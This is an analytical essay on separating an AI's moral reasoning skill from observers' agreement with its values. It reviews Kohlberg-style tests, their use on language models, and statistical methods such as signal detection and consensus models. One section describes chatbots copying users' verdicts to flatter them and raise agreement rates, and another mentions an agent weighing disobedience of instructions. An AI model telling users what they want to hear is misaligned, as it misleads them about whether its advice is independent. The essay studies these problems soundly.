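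Participants agreed more with the human answers, by 0.58 standard deviations, on questions with no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. They agreed more with the AI answers, by 0.49 standard deviations, on emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. Agreement with the two sets of answers did not clearly differ on less personal dilemmas, such as whether to divert a trolley.

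The results changed when Garcia and colleagues sorted the answers by who participants thought had written them. People then agreed more with the answers they believed were human in all three kinds of scenario, by between 0.31 and 0.67 standard deviations. However, this difference disappeared for the newer of the two models in the emotionally difficult dilemmas.

Participants formed their own beliefs about whether an AI wrote something while reading it, so they may have guessed "AI" because they disagreed, rather than disagreed because they believed an AI wrote it. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, raises the similar possibility that people who like an answer may decide that a human wrote it, to avoid the discomfort of siding with a machine.

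Myers and Everett provide better evidence that the label itself matters, because they chose which participants were told that the adviser was an AI. But they tested the label's effect on trust, not on agreement.

Garcia and colleagues also tested the effect of style by having GPT-3.5 shorten one set of AI answers and add typing errors. Participants then identified the source correctly less than 60% of the time, but the gap in agreement between human and AI answers did not change significantly. This counts somewhat against style as the main explanation for what people agree with. It counts less against the reply to Aharoni and colleagues, since people may well find a polished answer more intelligent without agreeing with it more.

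Participants tended to disagree with answers containing words like "lives" and "save", which often belonged to cost-benefit arguments, and to agree with answers containing "murder". Garcia and colleagues think people may have expected an AI to favour cost-benefit reasoning. If so, that expectation was wrong for these models. The 2024 version described the models as more utilitarian than people, but the published version found that they were not, and that the newer model was less utilitarian in the emotionally difficult dilemmas.

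The researchers averaged agreement with the verdict and agreement with the justification into one score, which limits what their experiment can show about competence. An answer gets the same half point from someone who accepts the verdict but finds the argument poor as from someone who rejects the verdict but finds the argument good. Testing whether people can recognise good reasoning behind a verdict they oppose would require keeping the two ratings separate.

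### Different standards for people and machines

So far I have assumed that observers apply the same moral standard whoever they are evaluating. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested this with 1,002 US adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a story in which a runaway mine train is about to kill four miners, and diverting it would kill one on a side track. They then said whether diverting the train was permissible.

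| Who acts or decides | Share who found it permissible |
|---|---|
| A repairman diverts the train | 71.1% |
| A repair robot diverts the train | 71.1% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers programmed diverts the train | 61.8% |
| The engineers program the robot to divert the train | 62.9% |

People therefore held the repairman and the robot to the same standard until the story mentioned the robot's programmers. The evidence for this change is modest. The drop for the programmed robot was statistically significant, but the drop for the engineers, compared with the unexplained robot, narrowly missed significance. Chen and Xie suggest that people may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or to leaving such decisions to a machine at all.

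The robot does the same thing in both stories, so an AI's agreement rate could change even if its verdicts don't. For example, a company's AI could agree with the public less often after an advertising campaign about the engineers who built it.

Whether people agree with an AI also depends on how the question is worded. Chen and Xie also asked whether the train *should* be diverted, and 89 participants said yes even though they had called diverting it impermissible. An AI that recommended diverting the train would agree with these participants on one question but not the other.

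Chen and Xie asked about acts, not about how well anyone had reasoned, but their participants' written explanations suggest another reason why an AI might get a low rating. About 8% of those who read about the robot, and 12% of those who read about the programmed robot, mainly objected that robots lack moral agency. Someone who holds this view may reject an AI's moral advice however good it is. Their rating would then reflect their opinion of machines as moral agents rather than the competence of this particular machine.

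### An experiment that would separate agreement from competence

None of the experiments above measured the judge's competence independently of the participants' reactions. They also differ in how well they isolate the other influences.

| | Agreement | Style | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Moore | Inferred from participants' politics | Not tested | Always an AI |
| Myers and Everett, first two studies | Measured on the case itself | Same short text for human and AI | Chosen by the researchers |
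| Aharoni and colleagues | One of ten ratings | Mixed with content | Hidden, then guessed |
| Garcia and colleagues | Verdict and reasons averaged | Altered in one set of answers | Guessed by participants |
| Chen and Xie | No judge's verdict to agree with | Not tested | Chosen by the researchers |

A better experiment would vary the quality of the reasoning and the participant's agreement with the verdict independently, while keeping style and source the same. In the bear hunt example, the researcher would first ask participants whether a licensed hunt is wrong, and then prepare four answers: a good and a bad argument that it is wrong, and a good and a bad argument that it is permissible.

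The bad arguments need flaws that the hunter and the vegetarian would both recognise. An answer might contradict itself halfway through, or leave out the fact that the hunter has a licence. People from both sides would check all four answers in advance, including those they agree with. The answers would all have the same length, tone and label. Each participant would read one at random and rate how well its author had reasoned.

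I invented the following average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, to show how to read such a result.

| | Participant shares the verdict | Participant rejects the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasoning | 6 | 4 |
| Bad reasoning | 5 | 2 |

The two columns would be the same if people rated only competence, and the two rows would be the same if they rated only agreement. In this example, people take two points off for bad reasoning by an opponent but only one for bad reasoning by an ally. Agreement matters more, adding two or three points, so an ally who reasons badly gets a higher rating than an opponent who reasons well. A company that chose its chatbot by such ratings could easily end up with the worse reasoner.

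In a smaller study with 189 participants, Myers and Everett varied the quality of advisers differently. They showed participants how advisers responded to three versions of the same dilemma. One adviser responded to the morally relevant changes and ignored the irrelevant ones, another responded to changes in the wrong way, and a third gave consistent advice throughout. Combining these advisers with verdicts that participants accept or reject would create a version of the experiment that doesn't rely on obvious blunders.

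Both approaches need somebody to decide what good reasoning is. Hunters and vegetarians can agree that an answer contradicts itself, but they probably won't agree on whether it gives enough weight to the bear's pain, and vegetarians may consider this the most important thing to get right. The experiment can therefore show whether people recognise competence despite a difference in values, but only for the parts of competence that both sides accept.

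### When the AI adapts to the user

Participants in all these experiments read fixed texts, so the AI could not adjust its verdict to match theirs. A chatbot often can, because the way users describe a problem can reveal the answer they hope for, as in "my selfish brother wants us to pay for his wedding."

In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) predicted that people would accept advice that fits their moral preferences and reject advice that doesn't. An AI that learned from these reactions would increasingly tell its users what they already believed, and could make their existing moral failings worse. This argument predates ChatGPT and is based on human psychology, not on measurements of how any AI system behaves.

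People can also get agreeable advice by choosing whom to ask. Liu and colleagues recall Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who can't decide whether to go to war or stay with his mother. If he consults a priest whose opinions he knows, he has partly chosen his answer. He at least knows that he picked the priest, whereas someone whose chatbot has adapted to their views may think they are getting an outside opinion.

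Even occasional copying would raise an agreement rate. Suppose an AI repeats the user's own verdict in a share m of cases and judges the rest for itself. If its agreement rate without any copying would be A, its actual rate is

m + (1 − m)A

The careful system from the previous section agreed with the vegetarian in 68% of cases, and the careless one in 80%. If both copied the vegetarian's verdict in a fifth of cases, their agreement rates would rise to about 74% and 84%. The careful system's rate would rise more because it disagreed more often, so copying also makes the two systems look more alike than they are.

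Comparing two observers, as in the previous section, can also help expose this copying. If the brother and his sister give the AI the same facts, and it tells him that the family should pay for the wedding but tells her that it shouldn't, it is probably repeating what each of them wants to hear.

The test is harder to interpret when users state their principles instead of their verdicts, because adapting to someone's values isn't necessarily flattery. Liu and colleagues were responding to a proposal by the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu for an AI adviser that would apply each user's declared principles. Such an adviser might tell a user who said they wanted to be more altruistic to give away most of their disposable income. Many users would hate this advice, even though it follows from their stated values. A flattering AI would tell them that they already give enough, and would get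 a higher agreement rate.

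## What did tests of human moral competence run into?

Long before anyone tested a chatbot, psychologists tried to measure moral competence in people, meaning how well a person reasons about a moral problem, whatever they conclude. The best-known tests never fully succeeded. One tends to give liberals higher scores than conservatives, and another depends on its designer's view of which moral arguments are good.

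### Scoring the reasons and ignoring the verdict

Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, interviewed people about moral dilemmas. In the most famous one, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Kohlberg cared more about people's reasons than about whether they thought Heinz should steal the drug. He sorted these reasons into six stages, and claimed that people in every culture go through the stages in the same order, though many stop before the end. Kunka (1985), in *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgment*, describes the stages roughly as follows.

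| Stage | Level | What the person bases moral judgements on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preconventional | Power and punishment |
| 2 | Preconventional | Mutual self-interest |
| 3 | Conventional | Obligations in personal relationships |
| 4 | Conventional | The good of society as a whole |
| 5 | Postconventional | The social contract and overall utility |
| 6 | Postconventional | Universal principles of justice |

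Kohlberg claimed that the stages describe only the *structure* of someone's reasoning, meaning the point of view they take and the kind of consideration they appeal to, and not its *content*, including their values and their verdict. One person might argue that Heinz shouldn't steal because he could go to prison, and another that he should steal because his wife's family will make him suffer if she dies. Both are worried about punishment, so both are at Stage 1. If Kohlberg was right, the vegetarian and the hunter could give the same judge the same score.

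Even some researchers who accepted the stages doubted this. It is hard to think of a Stage 5 or 6 argument for protecting someone's property at the cost of a woman's life. If there isn't one, nobody who thinks Heinz should leave the drug alone can get a top score. Defenders of the theory pointed out that people don't move steadily towards one verdict across all six stages. But the main critics largely accepted the early stages and disputed only the step from Stage 4 to Stage 5.

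Kohlberg spent the last decade of his life on a scoring system meant to remove content altogether. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) explains that the system removes content in four steps and treats even an appeal to law and order as a mixture of content and structure. Few people scored at Stage 5 in his interviews, and he eventually stopped scoring Stage 6 because he had so little evidence that people reasoned that way.

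Kohlberg still used Stage 6 to define the endpoint of moral development. He took it from John Rawls, who argued that fair principles are the ones people would choose if they didn't know what their position in society would be. The psychologists Robert Hogan and Nicholas Emler objected in 1978 that Kohlberg had "a theory of how to get to stage 6" but no proof that people who keep developing end up there. They thought the top of the scale was a projection of his own liberal values.

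The researcher's own values may also have influenced the interviews. Rest and colleagues observe that the people in Kohlberg's published interviews sounded like Rawls, while those in his critic Carol Gilligan's interviews sounded like feminists.

### A multiple-choice test

James Rest replaced the interview with the Defining Issues Test (DIT) in the 1970s. Participants read six dilemmas, each followed by a list of considerations phrased as questions. They rate the importance of each consideration, then rank the most important ones. For the Heinz dilemma, a Stage 4 question might be whether society can hold together if people break the law when it suits them, and a Stage 5 question might be whether the law protects everyone's basic rights.

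The best-known DIT score is the *P score*, which measures what percentage of the considerations someone ranks as most important are postconventional. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*, a newer index, N2, has largely replaced it, but most of the early debate was about the P score.

Rest and his colleagues preferred ratings to interviews because people often can't explain how they reached a judgement and find it easier to recognise a line of reasoning than to produce one. Kohlberg teased them that getting moral structure from a few ratings was like alchemy.

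The P score depends on which considerations someone thinks matter most, not on what they think Heinz should do. But those priorities are also part of their moral standard. Someone might rank the postconventional questions low, and so get a low P score, either because they can't follow them or because they follow them well but think that upholding the law is more important.

### Answering as someone with other politics

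Liberals tend to score higher on the DIT. Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999), in *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*, mention 37 statistically significant correlations between DIT scores and liberal political attitudes, usually between 0.40 and 0.60. Correlations of that size mean that DIT scores and political attitudes share 16% to 36% of their variance, so they overlap a good deal but are far from identical.

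Kohlberg and Rest thought political views follow from moral development. On this view, people at Stage 4 tend to be conservative and are likely to become more liberal if they mature further. Kunka points out the unflattering implication that adults remain conservative because their moral development stopped early. Hogan and Emler thought Stages 4 and 5 were just two political outlooks, neither more developed than the other.

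Emler, Renwick and Malone tested this in 1983. They had left-wing, moderate and right-wing participants complete the DIT as themselves, and then as they thought someone with a different political outlook would. If conservatives get low scores because they can't reason postconventionally, pretending to be a radical shouldn't raise their scores.

According to Kunka, right-wing participants who answered as radicals could reproduce the postconventional pattern of answers just as well as left-wing participants could reproduce the conservative one. Moderates could move their scores in either direction. Markoulis (1989), in *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, ran a similar experiment with 75 politically active students and graduates in a different political culture, and also took the results to support Emler's interpretation.

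Hogan had also designed a moral test, and people could shift their scores on that one too. Meehan, Woll and Abbott (1979) told participants to answer it as if they were applying for a job with a conservative or a liberal organisation, and their scores moved accordingly. When the researchers told them only to make a good impression, 12 people raised their scores, 8 lowered them and 5 didn't change theirs. Hogan accepted these results. He thought any test of adults' moral judgement would also measure their politics, and that people have different ideas of what a good answer is.

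Thornton and Thornton (1983) defended the DIT by arguing that Emler's right-wing participants might have spotted the postconventional questions by their fancy wording or critical tone towards the existing social order, without understanding them. Kunka agrees that the participants could have relied on political stereotypes. But this defence also weakens the test, because if conservatives can pick the postconventional questions without understanding them, liberals who get high scores when answering as themselves may not understand them either.

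One could ask for better proof of understanding, such as Rest's direct test of comprehension in 1973. In that test, only one of the 16 participants who never reasoned above Stage 4 could understand postconventional arguments. But Kunka wonders whether the criteria for understanding favoured people who accept those arguments. A defender of the theory could even insist that nobody fully understands postconventional reasoning until they see that it is better. Agreement would then be part of the definition of competence, and no critic of the theory could count as having understood it.

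After Emler, Palmer-Canton and St James published four more studies in 1998, Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999) replied in *What does the DIT measure?* They accept that people can change their scores by playing a part, but argue that this is no direct evidence about the test's validity. They have a point, since a personality test can work well for people who answer honestly even if job applicants can fake it.

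It is much easier to fake a lack of ability than an ability. A child who has never learned algebra, for example, can't pretend to be good at it. Emler's right-wing participants raised their scores when the researchers told them whom to imitate, which suggests that their low P scores reflected their opinions rather than a missing skill.

Narvaez and colleagues found some evidence that the DIT measures more than politics. They surveyed 96 members of two Minnesota churches, one liberal and one conservative, about their religious beliefs, political identity and opinions on issues such as abortion and free speech. P scores, religious beliefs and political identity together predicted these opinions very well (a multiple correlation of 0.79). The researchers conclude that moral judgement and ideology each contribute separately to these opinions.

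But participants reported their political identity on a single five-point scale from liberal to conservative. The DIT has six dilemmas, so it could easily pick up political values that one question misses. Those values would help predict the opinions in this survey, because participants got high scores for supporting civil liberties.

Some evidence also supports the theory's order of stages. *Stages of moral judgment development* analysed 55,319 cases and found that the order of the stages in people's answers fitted the theory well. Rest's early data also showed students moving from Stage 4 towards postconventional answers in late adolescence. But Kunka notes that young people in general were becoming more liberal at the time, and that higher education tends to make people more liberal. Even if everyone reached Stage 5 after Stage 4, this wouldn't show that Stage 5 is better.

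Rest and colleagues later tried to make the theory less partisan. They stopped tying postconventional thinking to Rawls and defined it as reasoning from shared ideals that are open to debate and to tests of logical consistency. This definition includes conservative and libertarian philosophers but excludes Nietzsche and anyone who bases moral duties on a claim to know God's will. The theory would therefore place a vegetarian's reasoning below the top level if it rested on the belief that God forbids us to kill animals, even if they applied that belief carefully to every case.

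### Rating the other side's arguments

Georg Lind noticed that people find it very hard to rate arguments by their moral quality when they disagree with the conclusion, much as the participants in the previous section found it hard to trust an adviser who disagreed with them. His Moral Competence Test, which he first developed in 1976, measures how well people can do this.

Participants read two stories in which the main character makes a difficult moral decision, and say how much they agree with each decision. They then rate six arguments for the decision and six against, with one argument on each side for each of Kohlberg's stages. According to the overview *Moral Competence Test (MCT)*, Lind defines moral competence as the ability to resolve conflicts through discussion based on one's own principles, without using force or deceit or giving in to others.

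The main result is the *C-score*, the share of the variation in someone's ratings that the quality level of the arguments explains:

C = 100 × SS_stage / SS_total

SS_total is the sum of the squared differences between each rating and the person's average rating. SS_stage is the same sum after replacing each rating with the average for its level.

The following toy version has three quality levels, each with one argument for and one against. Ratings run from −4 to 4, and the table lists them from the lowest quality level to the highest.

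| | Arguments for | Arguments against | C-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial rater | −2, 0, 2 | −2, 0, 2 | 100 |
| Partisan rater | 2, 2, 2 | −2, −2, −2 | 0 |
| Partly partisan rater | 0, 2, 4 | −4, −2, 0 | 40 |

The partly partisan rater's six ratings average 0, and their squares add up to 40. The averages for the three levels are −2, 0 and 2, so SS_stage is 2 × (4 + 0 + 4) = 16. Quality therefore explains 16/40, or 40%, of the variation. The other 60% comes from which side the argument is on.

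This design is clever because the vegetarian and the hunter could both score 100 while disagreeing about whether the hunt is wrong. But somebody still has to decide which arguments are good, which requires a moral theory.

Suppose the hunter rates arguments about a licensed bear hunt. The top argument in favour is that hunting keeps the forest healthy for everyone, and the top argument against is that animals have a right to life. The hunter accepts the test's ranking except for the argument about rights, which he thinks is poor because he doesn't believe animals have rights. He would think so even if it supported a conclusion he liked. He rates the arguments for the hunt −2, 0 and 2, and the arguments against it −2, 0 and −2.

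The hunter's SS_total is 13.3 and his SS_stage is 5.3, which gives him a C-score of 40. The partly partisan rater got the same score for favouring their own side, but the hunter lost his points because of a value difference about animals.

The C-score also doesn't depend on the direction of a person's ranking. Someone who gives 2, 0 and −2 on both sides, and so rates the worst arguments highest, gets 100. Lind separately reports which stages people prefer. A high C-score therefore shows that someone applies the same ranking to both sides, but that ranking could be bad.

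Biggs and Colesante (2015) studied the test in two US samples with 772 people in total. The results supported the test on the criteria Lind had proposed for judging it. But when the researchers controlled for which stages participants preferred, people with higher C-scores had less democratic attitudes and were more dogmatic. One possible reason is that a dogmatic person applies the same ranking rigidly to every argument, which tends to produce a high C-score.

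Whether this counts against the test depends partly on one's values, since a person might be good at moral reasoning and still be sceptical of democracy. But it is a problem for Lind, because he defines moral competence as an ability to settle conflicts through discussion, and dogmatism fits badly with that. He had argued in 2013 that decades of research showed moral competence to be a powerful predictor of social behaviour, but the US samples suggest that the C-score may sometimes predict the wrong kind of behaviour.

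### Giving the tests to language models

AI researchers soon took up these tests. MINT Lab describes work by Khandelwal and colleagues, who gave the DIT to several models of the GPT-4 generation in six languages. In English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, GPT-4's P scores were comparable to those of graduate students. In Hindi, ChatGPT and Llama2Chat did no better than random answers would.

The facsimile problem makes a high P score even harder to interpret for a model than for a person. Psychologists have written about the DIT for decades, and models may have learned from that writing. Emler's participants could raise their scores by imitating someone else, and language models are very good at imitation.

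The old dilemmas also appear in newer datasets. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, took 16 of them from Kohlberg's interview, the DIT and Lind's test, and had a language model write 144 new scenarios based on them.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) went back to scoring free-form answers by Kohlberg's stages. They collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six dilemmas, including Heinz's. They asked some questions directly, requested step-by-step reasoning in others, and sometimes told the model to answer as a moral philosopher. Automated graders assigned each answer to a stage.

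| Stage | Share of model answers | Typical share for humans, according to Kasat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

86% of the models' answers were at Stages 5 and 6. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. Telling a model to answer as a moral philosopher made little difference, probably because most models already answered that way.

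Kasat and colleagues call this *moral ventriloquism*. They suspect training has taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, though they admit their experiment can't prove it.

The human figures in the table are shaky because Kasat and colleagues base them partly on the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare and didn't measure Kohlberg's stages. But the models' results are odd even without those figures, because Kohlberg rarely found anyone at Stage 5.

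The automated graders are a bigger worry because they may give higher stages to answers containing phrases the models under test have learned to produce. The researchers acknowledge this risk and leave a comparison with human scorers to future work. Models that wrote in a denser and more complex style also tended to get higher stages. The three graders gave similar average stages, between 5.35 and 5.47, but this doesn't show that they gave the same stage to the same answer.

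Kasat and colleagues also looked for signs of incoherence. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. They argue that a system that responds identically to different problems isn't reasoning about them. But the answers were alike only in their stage. Someone who always argues from people's rights would also get the same stage every time, even if their answers about a broken promise and a crowded lifeboat were quite different. In Kohlberg's theory, that consistency would be a sign of maturity.

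Kasat and colleagues also compared each model's reasons with the action it chose, and the two mostly matched. But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that they considered more typical of Stage 3 or 4. They call this *moral decoupling* and regard it as a logical failure.

Kohlberg's central claim was that people at the same stage can reach opposite verdicts, so anyone who assigns a stage to the choice itself has given up this claim and gone back to scoring verdicts. Suppose a model argues from universal rights and concludes that Heinz must respect the owner's right to the drug. An observer who thinks the wife's right to life obviously comes first could easily call the model incoherent, when it only weighs the two rights differently. It would be an error, however, for a model to argue that Heinz should steal the drug and then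 choose to leave it.

For future tests, Kasat and colleagues propose dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the logically correct action. This could work well if "correct" means what follows from the reasons the model has given. If the researchers decide which action is correct, they will be measuring agreement again.

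## Can comparing many judges and observers separate skill from values?

Comparing many judges can separate skill from values if the judges all share one moral standard, or if somebody knows which verdicts are correct. Moral evaluations rarely meet either condition. Good statistical methods exist for similar problems, such as telling a skilled doctor from a cautious one, but when applied to moral verdicts, they tend to count an unusual standard as a lack of skill.

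### Skill and strictness

Signal detection theory grew out of tasks like spotting aircraft on a radar screen. Applied to moral verdicts, it assumes that each case gives the judge some amount of evidence that the act is wrong. Wrong acts give more of this evidence on average, but some permissible acts give more than some wrong ones. The judge calls an act wrong if the evidence exceeds a threshold.

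Skill is the distance between the two averages, called *separation* and measured in standard deviations. The threshold depends on the judge's values. A judge who minds letting a wrong pass more than condemning an innocent person will set it lower.

Suppose the evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for permissible acts and 2 for wrong acts. A strict judge has a threshold of 0.5 for calling an act wrong, and a lenient judge has a threshold of 1.5. Both judge 1,000 cases, half of them wrong acts.

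| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong acts missed (of 500) | 33 | 154 |
| Permissible acts condemned (of 500) | 154 | 33 |
| Correct verdicts | 81% | 81% |

The judges are equally skilled and accurate. But even with identical evidence, they disagree on the 24% of cases where the evidence falls between 0.5 and 1.5.

An observer who considers a missed wrong three times as bad as a false accusation gives the strict judge 253 penalty points (3 × 33 + 154) and the lenient judge 495. An observer with the opposite priorities reverses the ranking.

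The first observer may even prefer a less skilled judge. A third judge, with a separation of only 1.5 and a threshold of 0.1, would be right in 73% of cases, missing 40 wrong acts and condemning 230 permissible ones. It would receive 350 penalty points, compared with the lenient judge's 495, because its strictness suits the observer better.

An observer who knows the correct verdicts can remove the effect of strictness:

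separation = z(share of wrong acts condemned) − z(share of permissible acts condemned)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The strict judge's shares of 93% and 31% convert to 1.5 and −0.5, and the lenient judge's 69% and 7% convert to 0.5 and −1.5. Each judge's two values differ by 2, so the formula gives both judges the same skill.

But the vegetarian and the hunter disagree about which verdicts are correct. The careful system from earlier has the hunter's values and errs in 5% of cases. Suppose that both observers condemn 200 of the 1,000 acts, and only the vegetarian condemns the 300 contested ones. The system's separation is 3.3 when the hunter supplies the correct verdicts and 1.4 when the vegetarian does. The formula corrects for how much evidence a judge demands, but not for the observers' disagreement about whether things like the bear's pain count as evidence.

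The threshold isn't a pure measure of values either. A bias towards the word "no", like the one Huang found in Claude Sonnet 4.5, can make a judge look strict. A judge who expects most of the acts in a test to be wrong has good reason to demand less evidence before calling an act wrong, whatever their values.

### What the radiologists' patients revealed

Economists have separated skill from preferences in medicine. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, point out that researchers usually attribute differences between decision-makers entirely to preferences. They let skill vary too in their study of radiologists diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays.

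Patients reached these radiologists more or less at random, so each radiologist saw a similar mix of cases. If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss fewer cases. Chan and colleagues found that those radiologists tended to miss slightly more. Some radiologists must therefore have been better than others at reading the X-rays.

The researchers could count missed cases because some patients a radiologist had cleared turned out to have pneumonia soon afterwards. Even so, random assignment only narrowed skill and preference to a range of possible values.

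A tester can easily imitate random assignment by giving every AI system the same cases. Moral judgements have no equivalent of the later diagnosis, though. The tester can check the factual part of a moral judgement against events, such as whether a chemical leak reaches the river if an AI agent waits for permission to stop it. But events can't show whether a 10% risk of a spill was high enough to justify disobeying instructions.

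### Finding the answer key from agreement

An anthropologist visiting a village may not know the local beliefs about illness, or which villagers know them well. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed how to estimate both the beliefs and each villager's knowledge of them from how often the villagers agree with each other, a method called *cultural consensus theory*.

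It assumes that each person knows the answer to a question with probability D, which Romney and colleagues call the person's *cultural competence*, and otherwise guesses. Two people give the same answer if both know it, or if a guess happens to match. For yes-or-no questions, their match rate M is therefore

M = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / 2

which rearranges to

2M − 1 = D₁D₂

The left side is the agreement rate corrected for chance. It is 0 if either person only guesses, and 1 if both know everything.

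Two people give one equation with two unknowns, the same obstacle that the vegetarian met with a single agreement rate. But three people form three pairs, which give three equations with three unknowns. Suppose three judges match in 86%, 81.5% and 78% of cases:

| Pair | Match rate | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| First and second judge | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| First and third judge | 0.815 | 0.63 |
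| Second and third judge | 0.78 | 0.56 |

The judges' competences can be calculated without knowing any of the correct answers. Multiplying the first two corrected figures and dividing by the last gives 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, which is the square of the first judge's competence. The first judge therefore has a competence of 0.9, and the others have 0.8 and 0.7.

The next step is to infer the correct answers by giving more weight to more competent people. If someone with a competence of 0.8 answers "true" and someone with a competence of 0.2 answers "false", there is about an 86% probability that the correct answer is "true".

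Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. The competence estimates correlated at 0.93 with estimates from the real answer key. The method also recovered the correct answer to every question but one, which asked whether the star of *Spartacus* had the surname Burton. Most of the students wrongly thought so, and the inferred key included their mistake.

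### When the judges belong to two camps

Cultural consensus theory assumes that one answer key applies to everybody, that people answer independently, and that each person is equally competent on every question. The main check on these assumptions is a factor analysis, which looks for patterns in how often people agree with each other. If the assumptions hold, a single pattern should account for most of the agreement, and everyone should be positively related to it.

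Romney and colleagues used this check on data from Guatemala. When 24 people classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, the main pattern explained 69% of the variation and the next only 8%. When 23 people said whether each disease needed a hot or a cold medicine, the two largest patterns explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people's answers were negatively related to the first. The researchers concluded that the group shared no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

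Moral judges can violate the single-key assumption and still pass the check. Suppose two careless vegetarians and one careful hunter judge the 1,000 cases. The vegetarians err in 20% of cases (a competence of 0.6) and the hunter in 5% (a competence of 0.9). The vegetarians' standard and the hunter's lead to the same verdict in 70% of cases.

The two vegetarians have a corrected agreement of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Each vegetarian's corrected agreement with the hunter is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.216, where 0.4 is the corrected agreement between the two standards (2 × 0.7 − 1). Solving the equations gives the vegetarians their true competence of 0.6 but gives the hunter 0.36 instead of 0.9, so the most careful of the three judges looks the least competent.

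However many vegetarians take part, a lone hunter with a competence of 0.9 produces exactly the same agreement rates as a vegetarian with a competence of 0.36. Adding a second hunter exposes the problem, because the two hunters agree with each other far more than two incompetent vegetarians would.

Even then, the usual check could miss them. If nine vegetarians and two hunters all judge without error, the main pattern is nearly six times as large as the next. Romney and colleagues accepted a ratio of just over five as a good fit for the students' quiz. The calculation would give each hunter a competence of about 0.44 instead of 1.

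Later versions of the theory allow for several answer keys. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) describes cases where groups hold incompatible views, so there are several "ground truths". With enough hunters in the sample, such a method could score the careful hunter against the other hunters and recover the 0.9. An observer could then compare how carefully people in different moral camps judge, which is not possible with a single agreement rate.

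But competence in this sense only means knowing what one's group thinks. An anthropologist who had learned a village's moral rules perfectly would score 1 without accepting any of them. The only opponent of slavery in a town of slaveholders would score badly, and the calculation would not identify a second group from one person's answers.

The assumption of independence is a particular problem for language models, because many learn from similar text and may share mistakes. Suppose three models have the same moral standard. Two err in 30% of cases and always give identical verdicts, while the third errs in 5%. The method gives the first two a perfect competence of 1 and the third 0.36, so it ranks the models in the wrong order even though their values are the same.

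### Estimating each annotator's mistakes

Bayesian annotator models infer the correct labels and the annotators' reliability together, as cultural consensus theory does. They also distinguish false negatives (missing something that is there) from false positives (reporting something that isn't), as signal detection theory does. Many are variants of a method by Dawid and Skene.

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, applied such a model to more than 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people. The annotators marked which moral values a tweet, news extract or Reddit comment expressed, choosing from care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A person can recognise an appeal to sanctity without caring about sanctity, so this task should depend less on the annotator's own values than judging whether an act is wrong does.

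The researchers gave the same task to Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick and added each model to the pool as one more annotator.

| | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 19.4% | 16.1% |
| Human annotators | 52.7% | 10.1% |

The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators for balanced accuracy, which gives false positives and false negatives equal weight. Choosing those weights is a value judgement, as it was with the strict and lenient judges. An observer who minded false positives far more than false negatives would prefer the humans.

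People's labels largely determined the correct answers, yet people missed more than half of the values. This is possible because they rarely marked a value that wasn't there, so a single "yes" is strong evidence that the value is present. At the average human error rates, one "yes" and two "no"s are still about 1.6 times as likely for a text that expresses the value as for one that doesn't.

The data alone can't show that the annotators were mostly right. If someone reversed every correct label and swapped each annotator's successes and mistakes to match, the model would fit the data just as well. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity. Skorski and Landowska avoid it by building in a weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong. That assumption is reasonable for spotting values in a text, but for moral verdicts it would favour whatever most annotators believe.

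Many of the human annotators were "conservative" in the sense that they seldom marked a value as present. If each of them overlooks different texts at random, the model can allow for this by treating a "no" as weak evidence that the value is absent. But most of them might overlook the same texts, for instance because they count only values that the writer states outright. The model would then treat their agreement as evidence that they are right, and assign a high false-positive rate to an annotator who also counts values that are only hinted at.

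Skorski and Landowska think a conservative majority affected their estimates. The models' two error rates differed by only about 1.5 percentage points on average in the tweets and Reddit comments, which trained annotators had labelled, but by 8.7 points in the news extracts, which a large crowd had labelled. The researchers suggest the models look less balanced on the news extracts because the method seeks a consensus with many more conservative annotators.

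The news extracts also had only about 1.3 human annotations each. The researchers counted each language model as an annotator, so its own answers helped determine the labels they scored it against. With so few human labels per extract, this could have raised the models' scores considerably.

An independent expert also checked posts where a model had found many more moral values than people had, and mostly agreed with the model. In one of these posts, the writer asked whether President Macron should get rid of "the Algerian dictator" and complained that France had done little for earlier uprisings. No human annotator marked any moral value in it, while Claude marked care, fairness and authority. Claude may have detected values that the annotators missed, or it may just have a lower threshold for calling a remark moral. The expert's opinion can't settle which is true, because the expert has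 a threshold too.

### Matching the spread of opinion

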